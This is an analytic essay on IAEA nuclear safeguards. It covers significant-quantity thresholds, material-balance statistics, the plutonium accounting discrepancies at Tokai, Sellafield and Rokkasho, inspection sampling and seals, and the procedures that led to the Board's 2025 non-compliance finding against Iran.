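David Kyd, the Agency's spokesman, was more candid with the *Wall Street Journal*. He said the Agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but that its member states set them. The states preferred the higher figures partly because lower ones would cost more. He estimated that lower thresholds could easily double the $68 million the Agency then spent each year inspecting nuclear facilities.

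SAGSI had offered its figures from the start as provisional guidelines. This is a fair answer to anyone who reads 8 kg as a physical constant, but a less satisfactory reason for keeping provisional figures for nearly fifty years.

Outside experts disagreed about the proposal. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, wanted the plutonium figure cut to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory, opposed a lower standard. He accepted that skilled designers could manage with less material, but doubted that terrorists could. That doubt is reasonable, but the SQs are meant for detecting diversion by governments. Marilyn Meigs, an executive at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said that the campaigners' real aim was to close the reprocessing industry. Cochran did say that the world would be better off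 without weapons-usable material in commerce, but his estimate could be right whatever his aim.

A lower threshold would mean earlier shutdowns and more inspections. Cochran and Paine imagined a small fuel plant where plutonium gradually builds up inside the equipment and the operator can measure it only roughly. The uncertainty would pass 1 kg within the first year and reach 8 kg after about five. With their 1 kg threshold, the Agency would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out in the first year, about four years sooner than with an 8 kg threshold. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium SQ would require about twice as many inspections. This is only a rough guide, because the conversion times also affect how often inspectors come, but he is surely right that a chronically underfunded agency could not make the change without a political fight. Moore notes that the United States Department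 of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium in its own work because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

The critics have the better case on the technical question, since the Agency's own spokesman conceded that the values were too high. The Agency's remaining defence is that governments would have to pay for a stricter standard and accept the extra inspections. This does not make 8 kg the right estimate, but a stricter threshold would not help inspectors detect much if member states would not fund it.

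### The line at 20 per cent

A more recent argument concerns the boundary between high and low enriched uranium. One SQ is 125 kg of uranium at exactly 20 per cent enrichment, with a timeliness goal of one month, but about 375 kg just below 20 per cent, with a goal of one year. Uranium's usefulness to a weapons programme does not change so abruptly. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium just below the boundary, which counts as one indirect-use SQ, would supply about three direct-use SQs after further enrichment.

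This mattered less when power reactors used fuel enriched below 5 per cent, but many designs for small modular reactors call for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium. In June 2024 the physicist Scott Kemp and four co-authors, including Garwin, published an article in *Science* on its weapons potential. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) that the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons was preparing to ask the National Academies to study the risks. The agency's administrator listed reactor type and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel as important factors. Assessing these factors might be more accurate than using a single boundary, but it would be harder to do uniformly.

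Lisa Marshall, the president of the American Nuclear Society, responded that any new definition of weapons-usable material should come from international co-operation and consultation with the IAEA, as Energy Central reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*. She feared that a separate American rule would damage shared non-proliferation goals. Her objection is mainly to the procedure, but it has some merit. The 20 per cent line is useful partly because everyone uses it, and a country that changes it alone gives others an excuse to do the same.

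### Whether the warning comes in time

Cochran accepts the Agency's conversion time of seven to ten days for metal, which he finds consistent with the American wartime record. He objects to the one-month detection goal because a fully prepared state could finish its weapon components before the Agency was due to notice the loss. Even if inspectors noticed within days, diplomats would have too little time to stop the work. Cochran doubts that the Agency's staff could write their report, and the Board pass it to the Security Council, before the components were ready. He adds that the Agency inspects less often than its goals imply because money is short and member states resist inspections.

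More frequent inspections would help with the first problem but would not solve the second. If a state has separated plutonium and everything else is ready, even perfect inspection gives only a week or so of warning. Governments can get more time only by keeping such material out of national control, which is close to what the Acheson-Lilienthal group proposed in 1946. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center similarly argues against allowing sensitive fuel-making without highly credible assurances of timely detection. It also complains that the response to accounting discrepancies at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe has been "anything but timely".

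The Agency answered in its 1983 booklet that sudden removal of a large amount seemed less likely than slow removal, because a state that wanted to use its declared material quickly could instead withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. A state that takes small amounts needs a long time to collect one SQ, so detection within days matters less. But the Agency also expected more countries to become capable of a sudden diversion as enrichment and reprocessing spread.

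The conversion times also rest on pessimistic assumptions, which gives inspectors some extra time. A state that still has to build a workshop or test its processes will need longer than ten days, so discovery after a month may be early enough. Inspectors have the least extra time when a state has prepared everything, and other governments have the most reason to fear such a state.

Inspectors can meet these goals only if they have access, and a stricter goal would not give it to them. By 13 November 2026, when Reuters published *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had kept inspectors out of its bombed sites for about seventeen months, though the detection goal for high enriched uranium is one month.

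## The material balance and what it can detect

Inspectors are supposed to notice within a month if 8 kg of separated plutonium, one significant quantity (SQ), has gone missing. Whether they can depends on how accurately the plant measures its plutonium. Where fuel is stored in sealed assemblies, they mainly have to count the assemblies. In a large plant that dissolves spent fuel in acid, the measurement error over a year is many times 8 kg, and critics have argued since 1990 that accounting cannot meet the goal there.

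### Keeping the books

The Agency treats each plant as one or more material balance areas. The state reports what enters and leaves an area and what is inside it on the day of a count, but not ordinary movements within it. Most plants have a single area, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), though reprocessing plants and other large sites often need several. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can also request a special area around a commercially sensitive step, which partly addresses West Germany's old worry about industrial espionage.

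Material is measured at key measurement points, where it is in a form that can be weighed or sampled. Points on the area's boundary, such as the tank that receives freshly dissolved fuel, are used to measure flow, and points inside the area are used to measure stock.

The accounts run from one physical inventory to the next, usually for about a year. At the start, the operator lists and measures everything in the area to get the opening inventory, PB. During the year the operator records increases, X, which are mostly receipts, and decreases, Y, which are mostly shipments and measured waste. The operator also enters calculated amounts for changes that happen without anything crossing the boundary, such as a reactor making plutonium and using up uranium, or plutonium-241 decaying in storage. At the end of the year the operator measures everything again to get the closing inventory, PE, which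 is also the opening inventory for the next year.

The opening inventory plus increases minus decreases is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the amount the operator actually finds:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Consider a small plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium powder:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory (PB) | 40.0 |
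| Receipts (X) | 200.0 |
| Fuel shipped and waste measured (Y) | 198.0 |
| Book inventory (PB + X − Y) | 42.0 |
| Closing inventory (PE) | 40.8 |
| MUF | 1.2 |

The operator has found 1.2 kg less than the books require. MUF can also be negative, when the operator finds more than expected.

The MUF does not include every discrepancy. When a plant receives a drum, it first records the weight the sender declared. If the sender declared 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the receiver reports a "shipper/receiver difference" of 5 kg and corrects its books. The missing 5 kg no longer affects the receiver's MUF, so inspectors have to follow both the MUF and the shipper/receiver differences. Two of the best-known discrepancies at reprocessing plants first appeared as shipper/receiver differences.

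The state must report each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month, and the full balance within 30 days of the physical inventory. The Agency may therefore not learn of a shipment made on the first of the month until two months later. It could not meet a one-month detection goal from these reports alone, even if every figure were exact.

### Items and bulk material

Material is in item form when it consists of individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums. Liquids, gases and powders are bulk material, and so are fuel pellets if nobody tracks them one by one. Most reactors and fuel stores handle only items. Plants that convert or enrich uranium, or make or reprocess fuel, handle bulk material.

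At an item plant, inspectors count the units, check their identification and confirm that nobody has opened them. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. If the books list 144 assemblies and the store holds 143, measurement error cannot explain the difference. The cause may be a clerical mistake, but inspectors have a specific assembly to look for. A log of the questions put to an AI advisor would resemble this kind of inventory.

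Operators of a bulk plant should expect a nonzero MUF, because the plant's scales, samples and laboratory analyses all have errors. Some material, called hold-up, also stays behind in pipes, filters and equipment after the plant shuts down. Operators estimate hold-up with models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements, and they may recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant. If they underestimate it, the books show a loss even though no material has left the building. A bulk plant that reported a MUF of exactly zero every year would suggest that someone was adjusting the figures.

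Counting items also doesn't show exactly how much plutonium a spent fuel assembly contains. That amount is calculated from how the reactor ran. An inspector who finds the assembly intact knows that the plutonium is still inside. The error in the calculation can be found only when a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and measures the plutonium.

### False alarms and missed losses

The operator combines the errors of all the measurements into a standard deviation for the MUF, written σ. If the errors follow a bell curve and nobody has diverted material, the MUF will be within one σ of zero in about two years out of three, and within two σ in about 19 years out of 20.

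The IAEA's table of expected errors in material balances gives 0.5 per cent for plants that make plutonium fuel. For the 200 kg that passed through the small plant, σ is therefore 1 kg. Even if no material were diverted, the plant would report a MUF of 1.2 kg or more in about one year in nine, so this result is no reason for alarm.

Inspectors need a threshold for raising an alarm. If it is too low, plants that have lost no material will often trigger false alarms, and if it is too high, the Agency will miss real losses. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who wrote the 2005 NPEC paper on safeguarding fuel production, says the Agency's advisory group set guidelines in the 1970s of a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

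The smallest loss that meets this standard takes two steps to calculate. An honest plant's MUF exceeds 1.645σ only 5 per cent of the time, so the alarm threshold goes there. If the plant has really lost an amount L, its MUF will scatter around L instead of around zero. For 95 per cent of those results to be above the threshold, L has to be a further 1.645σ higher. The two steps add up to 3.29σ, so that

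detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

where throughput is the amount of material that passes through the plant between inventories. For the small plant this is 3.29 × 0.005 × 200 kg, or about 3.3 kg. Since that is less than 8 kg, a yearly balance is accurate enough to detect the loss of one SQ. A stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise the multiplier from 3.29 to 3.97 and the detectable loss to about 4 kg.

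The smallest detectable loss grows in proportion to throughput, but the SQ stays the same. Every type of plant therefore has a size beyond which a yearly balance cannot reliably detect the loss of one SQ. The last column of the table applies the formula to the Agency's expected errors.

| Type of plant | Expected error (one σ) | Throughput at which the detectable loss reaches one SQ |
|---|---|---|
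| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 152 SQs |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 101 SQs |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 61 SQs |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% | 38 SQs |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1.0% | 30 SQs |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 8 SQs |
| Separate waste storage | 25% | 1 SQ |

For an enrichment plant handling low enriched or natural uranium, 152 SQs is about 11.4 tonnes of uranium-235, the amount in roughly 1,600 tonnes of natural uranium. For a reprocessing plant, 30 SQs is only about 243 kg of plutonium. The material balance works better at enrichment plants mainly because their measurement error is a fifth as large. They also handle a gas of uniform composition, which is presumably much easier to measure than dissolved spent fuel. But a good balance at an enrichment plant is less reassuring than these figures suggest. Lyman points out that the main dangers are that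 a state could reconfigure a declared plant to make highly enriched uranium, or run a secret plant on undeclared feed. If the state ran a secret plant, the books for the declared uranium could still balance perfectly.

### A plant the size of Rokkasho

In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. The plant was to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With an error of 1 per cent and one physical inventory a year, Miller put the detectable loss at 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 SQs. Lyman's paper recounts his argument.

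A detectable loss of 246 kg implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023) gives a more recent, lower estimate of about 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity, which reduces the detectable loss to 217 kg, or 27 SQs. The difference hardly affects Miller's argument.

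Inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss smaller than 246 kg, so it is slightly misleading to describe that figure, as Lyman does, as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before anyone could be 95 per cent certain that it had happened. The alarm threshold in Miller's case is 123 kg, half the detectable loss, and a true loss of that size would set off the alarm half the time. But the test is almost useless for detecting a loss of one SQ (8 kg), which raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

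The Agency knew about the problem, and for some years it judged large plants by an "accountancy verification goal" based on what measurements at a given plant could realistically detect. Lyman reports that this goal was missing from the revised inspection criteria of 1991 and from the 2001 glossary. Some people saw its removal as a move to a stricter standard, but it did not make the measurements more accurate, and Lyman suspected that it concealed how poor the results were.

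Lyman also proposes accepting more false alarms, as people have accepted stricter airport searches since the attacks of September 2001. The formula shows that this would help very little. If the Agency allowed a false alarm one year in five, the detectable loss at Miller's plant would still be about 186 kg. At one year in two, it would be 123 kg, or 15 SQs. A false alarm at a reprocessing plant also does much more harm than one at an airport, since it may mean shutting the plant and it puts a government under suspicion. Detecting 8 kg by yearly accounting alone would require an error of about 0.03 per cent, roughly a thirtieth of the error the Agency expects.

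The Agency's 2022 glossary still gave the expected error for plutonium reprocessing as 1 per cent, the same figure as in Miller's paper. In 2005, Lyman cited the unchanged figure as the best sign that measurement had barely improved. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Agency set these values in the 1970s at a level that plants could reach in normal operation, and it regularly updates a separate set of targets for individual measurements. A modern plant may well do better than 1 per cent, but is unlikely to do thirty times better.

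### What happened at Tokai and Sellafield

Operators at real plants have reported discrepancies of many SQs, and some took years to resolve. Lyman's paper collects the main cases.

The first was at a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made mixed oxide fuel. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. PNC worked with the American laboratory at Los Alamos on a system to measure this hold-up in place, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Fifteen per cent of that is more than 10 kg, so even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the measurements could not rule out the loss of one SQ.

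The Agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, take out the powder and analyse it. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, recovered the powder and installed new equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. This strongly suggests that most of the missing plutonium had been in the gloveboxes all along, although just under 10 kg could still be more than one SQ. The operator had to produce the material because a better calculation would not have settled the matter.

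Scrap at Tokai raised a similar difficulty. According to press reports in the mid-1990s, the site held 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap from decades of fuel research. Much of it was too impure to measure well from outside, with errors of 10 to 50 per cent. Even a 10 per cent error on 150 kg is 15 kg, which makes the smallest detectable loss about 49 kg, or six SQs. The Agency wanted PNC to purify the scrap so that laboratories could analyse it properly, but the two did not formally agree on this until 1998.

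The reprocessing plant at Tokai had an even larger discrepancy. In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel was supposed to contain. This was about 25 SQs and nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later, the government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes left over from the fuel and 29 kg to the decay of plutonium into americium, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

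Even if the 59 kg figure is right, its significance depends on the kind of error involved. The plant had handled about 7 tonnes over 25 years, or about 280 kg a year. Suppose its yearly error was 1 per cent, or 2.8 kg. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel out, and the total σ over 25 years would be only about 14 kg. A discrepancy of 59 kg would then be more than four σ, too large to put down to chance. But if the same bias recurred every year, perhaps because the reactor operators consistently overestimated the plutonium in their fuel, the errors would add up to about 70 kg, and 59 kg would be unremarkable. Someone has to judge which kind of error the plant had, because the total alone doesn't show it.

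The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England lost track of plutonium because of an accident. In February 2005 an audit reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg for the Sellafield site. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), insisted that no material had left its plants and praised THORP's accounting as the most advanced in the world. In May the public learned that a pipe feeding one of THORP's two accountancy tanks had been leaking for about nine months. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had escaped, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium.

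The accountants found the leak before the safety instruments, several of which were faulty. In March 2005 they noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference, and a month later the company confirmed the leak. By then it had lost track of nearly 24 SQs at the point where it measured incoming fuel. Nobody was trying to hide this loss, whereas a government diverting plutonium would try to make the figures look ordinary. Lyman found no indication that Euratom noticed the leak any sooner, though it inspected the plant to the same standard of one SQ in one month, had the operator's accounts and ran its own statistical tests.

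In France, Euratom reported an "unacceptable" plutonium MUF at the Cadarache fuel plant in 2002. It took about two years to accept the explanation, which involved disagreements between inspectors' and operators' measurements, and old material with poor records. None of these cases is evidence of diversion, and the known causes are ordinary industrial ones. But the cases show that a large discrepancy can persist for far longer than the month in which inspectors are supposed to detect a loss.

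### More frequent balances

Miller suggested improvements that might change his conclusion, including weekly balances and better measurement of waste. Shorter periods help because less material passes through the plant in each one. At 7.5 tonnes a year, monthly throughput is 625 kg and the smallest detectable loss is about 21 kg. Weekly throughput is about 144 kg, and the smallest detectable loss falls below 5 kg. Miller concluded that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden removal of one SQ.

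The plant cannot shut down for a physical inventory every week, however, because each inventory takes about a week. Near-real-time accountancy is meant to avoid the shutdown by having the operator give the Agency frequent data on stocks and flows, and estimate the contents of equipment that nobody can measure while it is running.

Testing every week creates more opportunities for false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per test, a plant where nothing had been diverted would have two or three a year. Bringing the risk back to 5 per cent for the whole year would require a rate of about 0.1 per cent per test, which raises the detectable loss to just under 7 kg. By the same arithmetic, the operator would have to estimate the plutonium inside the running equipment to within about 0.6 kg for the test to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably.

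THORP is a discouraging precedent. In 2001 BNFL and Euratom officials described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational", but after the leak BNFL wrote that its accounting system was not designed to track material in close to real time. Lyman called the earlier claim a bluff. The leak shows that the system in use did not do what its owners had said it would, but it does not rule out that a better one could.

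Slow removal is harder to detect. A state that took 8 kg in equal weekly amounts over a year would remove only about 150 g at a time, a tenth of the weekly σ. Sequential tests, which are meant for this case, add up the weekly results and raise an alarm when the running total has drifted further than chance would explain. They can reveal a loss months before the annual inventory, especially if the state takes most of the material during one part of the year.

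But if the state spreads its removals evenly, a sequential test gains very little sensitivity. Each week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory, so adding the weekly MUFs cancels the inventories in between. The sum is the first inventory plus all receipts, minus all shipments and the last inventory, which is the annual MUF with the annual error. A scale that reads slightly high in January will probably still read high in June, and weighing more often does not correct it. Frequent balances therefore help much more against sudden theft than against gradual theft.

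Seals and cameras can partly compensate for an inaccurate material balance. If inspectors can reliably monitor every route by which plutonium could leave, a 50 kg discrepancy is more likely to be plutonium still in the pipes. They can then meet the goal without an accurate balance, but they are relying on a record of movements because they could not measure the stock accurately.

### Rokkasho in 2026

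Rokkasho is the largest test of these methods, and it has still not gone into commercial operation. Japan Nuclear Fuel Ltd. began building the plant in 1993 and planned to finish it in 1997. By May 2026 it had postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The official deadline was the end of March 2027, although the governor of the surrounding prefecture said the company would definitely miss it. In late July the company was still preparing detailed design documents for hearings with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. According to a September Japan Times article carried in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), the country's reprocessing policy had no clear path forward.

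The company's January 2026 plan starts with 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the six months to March 2028 and rises to 3.2 tonnes in the financial year 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). With a 1 per cent error, the smallest detectable loss would be about 20 kg in those six months and 105 kg (13 SQs) in 2030. A neighbouring plant is due to put 2 tonnes of plutonium into fuel in 2030. Its expected error is smaller, but the smallest detectable loss would still be about 33 kg.

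An international team had been developing Rokkasho's safeguards since the early 1990s, and Lyman thought they should count as the state of the art. But by 2005 he had seen no report claiming that they could meet the Agency's detection goals. Private communications suggested to him that the Agency itself was not convinced, though this is hard to check. His more important objection is that the system was designed under cooperative conditions. Its developers named "open and full cooperation between all parties" as the most important factor in their success, and the Agency shares an analytical laboratory with the operator. Japan has been willing to cooperate in this way, but a government that planned to divert plutonium might not be, and safeguards exist largely because of such governments.

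### When the figures need interpreting

Counting can replace a judgment about purpose only if the loss that matters is larger than the measurement error. A missing fuel assembly meets this condition, and so does 8 kg of plutonium at the small fuel plant in the example. At a plant with a σ of 75 kg, a MUF of 50 kg is ordinary, but it could also appear if the state had taken six SQs. Inspectors who report no diversion in such a case also rely on other evidence, such as camera footage, operating records and their experience of how the plant normally runs.

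Even a result above the alarm threshold does not prove a diversion. Suppose ten of 1,000 yearly balances involve a diversion large enough for the test to detect 95 per cent of the time. The test will detect nine or ten of them, but it will also give about 50 false alarms among the other 990, so only about one alarm in six will be real. If 100 of the balances involved a diversion, about two alarms in three would be real. The chance that an alarm is real therefore depends on how likely diversion was to begin with, and an estimate of that is partly an opinion about the government concerned. The Agency can avoid forming this opinion by treating every alarm as a reason to look for the material, whichever state is involved.

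## How inspectors check the figures and what follows a discrepancy

The operator of a plant supplies most of the figures in its material balance, and the state passes them on to the Agency. A government that wanted plutonium for a weapon could falsify them. If someone takes 8 kg from a store and the operator keeps listing the containers as full, the receipts, shipments and inventories still add up and the MUF is zero. The IAEA glossary calls this "diversion into D", after the statistic for the difference between what operators declare and what inspectors measure. The accounts alone cannot reveal it, so inspectors have to measure what is in the containers.

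### Checking the documents

Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, and both with what they see at the plant. A government that prepared its records carefully could pass this check, so records kept by somebody else are more useful. The Agency tries to match every reported shipment with a reported receipt. Each quarter it sends states a list of the international transfers it could not match, leaving out amounts below about 0.002 significant quantities (SQs), or 16 g of plutonium. A state that falsified its paperwork to hide an export would need the receiving country's help. Matching is weaker evidence when both plants are in one country, because the government could order both operators to report the same false figure.

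A state might also move material from one plant to another so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this "borrowing", inspectors can visit both plants at about the same time. At some fuel plants, the operator instead sends daily figures for receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date to compare the entries with what they find at the plant, so the operator has to commit to its figures before it knows when anyone will check them.

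States get advance notice of most inspections. Iran's agreement, which follows the standard model, requires at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice for most other plants (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974). The IAEA may make some routine inspections unannounced.

### Choosing which containers to measure

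Measuring every container in a large store would take too long, so inspectors choose a random sample. They want a good chance of picking at least one falsified container if the state has removed one SQ. The glossary gives this formula for the number to check:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers in the store, b is the accepted chance of missing the loss, and d is the number of containers the state would have to falsify to obtain one SQ. If inspectors check n of the N containers, each container has a probability of 1 − n/N of going unchecked. The chance that all d falsified containers go unchecked is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

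Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. One SQ is 8 kg, so the state would have to empty four containers, and d is 4. The Agency commonly uses three levels of detection:

| Chance of detecting the loss | Accepted chance of missing it (b) | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 subtracted from 1, or 0.1 | 44 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 6 |

The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the chance of a miss. With 44 checks, the exact chance of missing all four empty containers is 9.4 per cent.

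A larger store needs a larger sample. If the store held 1,000 of the same containers, inspectors would have to check 438 of them for a 90 per cent chance of detection. An opinion poll needs only about a thousand people for a country of almost any size, because it estimates a proportion. Inspectors, however, are looking for four particular containers, which are harder to find among 1,000 than among 100.

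Even a 20 per cent chance of detection is useful if inspectors return regularly. If they drew a fresh sample every month and the four containers stayed empty, they would have about an even chance of finding one within three months and a 93 per cent chance within a year. That may be enough to deter a government, but it is slow if the goal is to detect the loss within a month.

The state does not have to empty the containers completely. It could take a little from each of many:

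| How the state takes 8 kg | Falsified containers (d) | Checks for 90% detection | What the measurement must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg from each | 4 | 44 | An empty container |
| 400 g from each | 20 | 11 | A fifth of the contents missing |
| 160 g from each | 50 | 5 | 8 per cent of the contents missing |

If a state spreads a theft across more containers, taking less from each, inspectors are more likely to pick a falsified container but less likely to notice that material is missing. They therefore use several methods, from a quick test on many containers to a precise measurement on a few.

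The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified container they check. If their instrument identified only four in five of those containers, 44 checks would give about an 82 per cent chance of detection instead of 90.

### Measuring independently

In the quickest test, an inspector holds a detector to a container to check whether it emits the expected kind of radiation, which would expose an empty container or a crude dummy. To estimate how much plutonium is inside, inspectors can use a neutron counter. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, and the counter detects these bursts. For a more precise result, inspectors weigh the container and have a laboratory analyse a small sample. They can also examine spent fuel with a gamma-ray imaging instrument that can show whether a single fuel pin is missing from an assembly.

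Inspectors still need the operator's help. Under Iran's agreement, they may not run any part of a plant or direct its staff, so they have to ask if they want a vessel opened. They may watch the operator take samples, and they may obtain duplicates. They may also check the calibration of the plant's instruments and, where the state has agreed, install their own.

The agreement also limits inspectors' time. At a plant handling more than a few kilograms of plutonium, routine inspection may take up to 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the inventory or the annual throughput, whichever is larger, in kilograms of plutonium. The limit is at least one and a half person-years, or 450 person-days. It is 600 person-days for a plant with 400 kg and about 2,440 for one with 6,600 kg, which is about what Rokkasho would separate in a year at full capacity. The larger plant has more than sixteen times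 as much plutonium, but its limit is only about four times as high. The negotiators probably expected some economies of scale, but the number of random checks a store needs grows in proportion to the number of containers.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

After measuring a container, inspectors can seal it so that they don't have to measure it again at every visit. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the container, but does not prevent them from doing so. Passive seals have no electronics, but each has its own number and distinctive markings, so a replacement is hard to pass off as the original. Active seals run on a battery, monitor a loop such as a fibre-optic cable, and record every opening and closing.

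Inspectors examine the seal on a container, how it is attached, and the container itself, because someone could leave the seal intact and cut through the back. Cameras record what happens between visits, and radiation detectors can register spent fuel passing through a doorway. Some of this equipment sends its data and operating status to Vienna, so the Agency can learn of a failed camera in time to repair it.

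These devices maintain continuity of knowledge. If inspectors measure a drum in January, seal it and find the seal and drum intact in June, they can still rely on the January measurement. If the seal is broken, they no longer know what is in the drum, but this does not show that anything is missing, because a worker may have broken the seal by accident. According to the glossary, inspectors ultimately resolve such cases by verifying the material itself, so a broken seal usually means extra work if they can reach the material. Where the material would be hard to measure again, the Agency normally uses two devices in case one fails.

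Inspectors who return after a gap in the record can establish what material is there when they arrive, but they cannot fill the gap, because a new camera cannot show where the material was in the meantime.

### From a discrepancy to a special inspection

The Agency calls an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, a discrepancy. Inspectors look for an innocent cause, such as a clerical error. The Agency reports each inspection's results to the state, usually within 60 days, and notes any unresolved discrepancies. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, the Agency may conclude that declared material is missing.

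An anomaly is more serious than a discrepancy. It is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that prevents the Agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Possible anomalies include a large unexplained difference in a material balance and evidence that someone has tampered with a camera. Refusing inspectors access also counts, so a state cannot escape suspicion by keeping them away from a store whose contents would not match its records.

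The state must send the Agency a special report without delay if it has reason to believe it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, or if damage to the containment has unexpectedly made unauthorised removal possible. The Agency can ask for more detail. If the state's explanations and the routine inspections do not give the Agency enough information, it may seek a special inspection, which can include places that routine inspectors may not enter.

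The Agency must consult the state before a special inspection and get its agreement to the extra access. Special inspections are therefore least effective against a government with something to hide. If the government refuses, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

### Paragraphs 18 and 19

Two paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 set out what the Board can do next. Under paragraph 18, the Board may decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted material, and call on the state to take it without delay. The state can't postpone the action by starting a legal dispute.

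If the Board finds that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to nuclear weapons, paragraph 19 allows it to report the state to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly under Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* describes paragraph 19 as one of two routes to a finding of non-compliance. The other is Article XII.C itself, under which inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.

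Paragraph 19 puts the burden on the state. Carlson, drawing on the American review of the negotiations, explains that the drafters doubted the Agency could ever prove a diversion. They wanted the Board to be able to act if suspicion remained after inspectors had done what they could. On Carlson's reading, a state that refuses to cooperate commits a serious breach of its agreement, and the Board can find non-compliance without deciding whether the state diverted anything. He sets a higher standard of proof for a finding of diversion, but a state can be in breach simply because it fails to account for its uranium.

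The drafters also wanted to protect states from complaints about trivial matters. The Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. If the state ignores this opportunity, the case against it becomes stronger.

Paragraph 19 does not specify why the Agency must be unable to verify, so a literal reading would cover many states that nobody wants to send to the Security Council. It would include eleven states with little or no nuclear material, about which the Agency has reached no conclusion. It would also include states with a large reprocessing plant, where the Agency cannot rule out the loss of one SQ by accounting alone, however cooperative the operator. The Board therefore has to judge whether the state is to blame for the uncertainty and whether the matter is grave enough, and its 35 members are governments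 with interests of their own. Carlson notes that the Board considered breaches by South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–08 very serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. By 2022 the Board had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the Board made a new finding that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces the resolution. According to MyJoyOnline, a central issue was that Iran had not credibly explained traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. The Board did not claim that any of Iran's declared uranium was missing, or find that Iran was building a bomb.

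Nineteen members voted for the resolution. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, as DW reported. A later resolution, published by the IAEA (2025), lists five earlier ones, adopted between June 2020 and November 2024, that used paragraph 18's "essential and urgent" wording. The Agency estimates conversion times in days, weeks and months, but its Board spent five years asking for explanations before it found non-compliance.

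Iran answered by announcing that it would open a new enrichment site. The same day, it declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the Agency, probably the same site. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined the twelve-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

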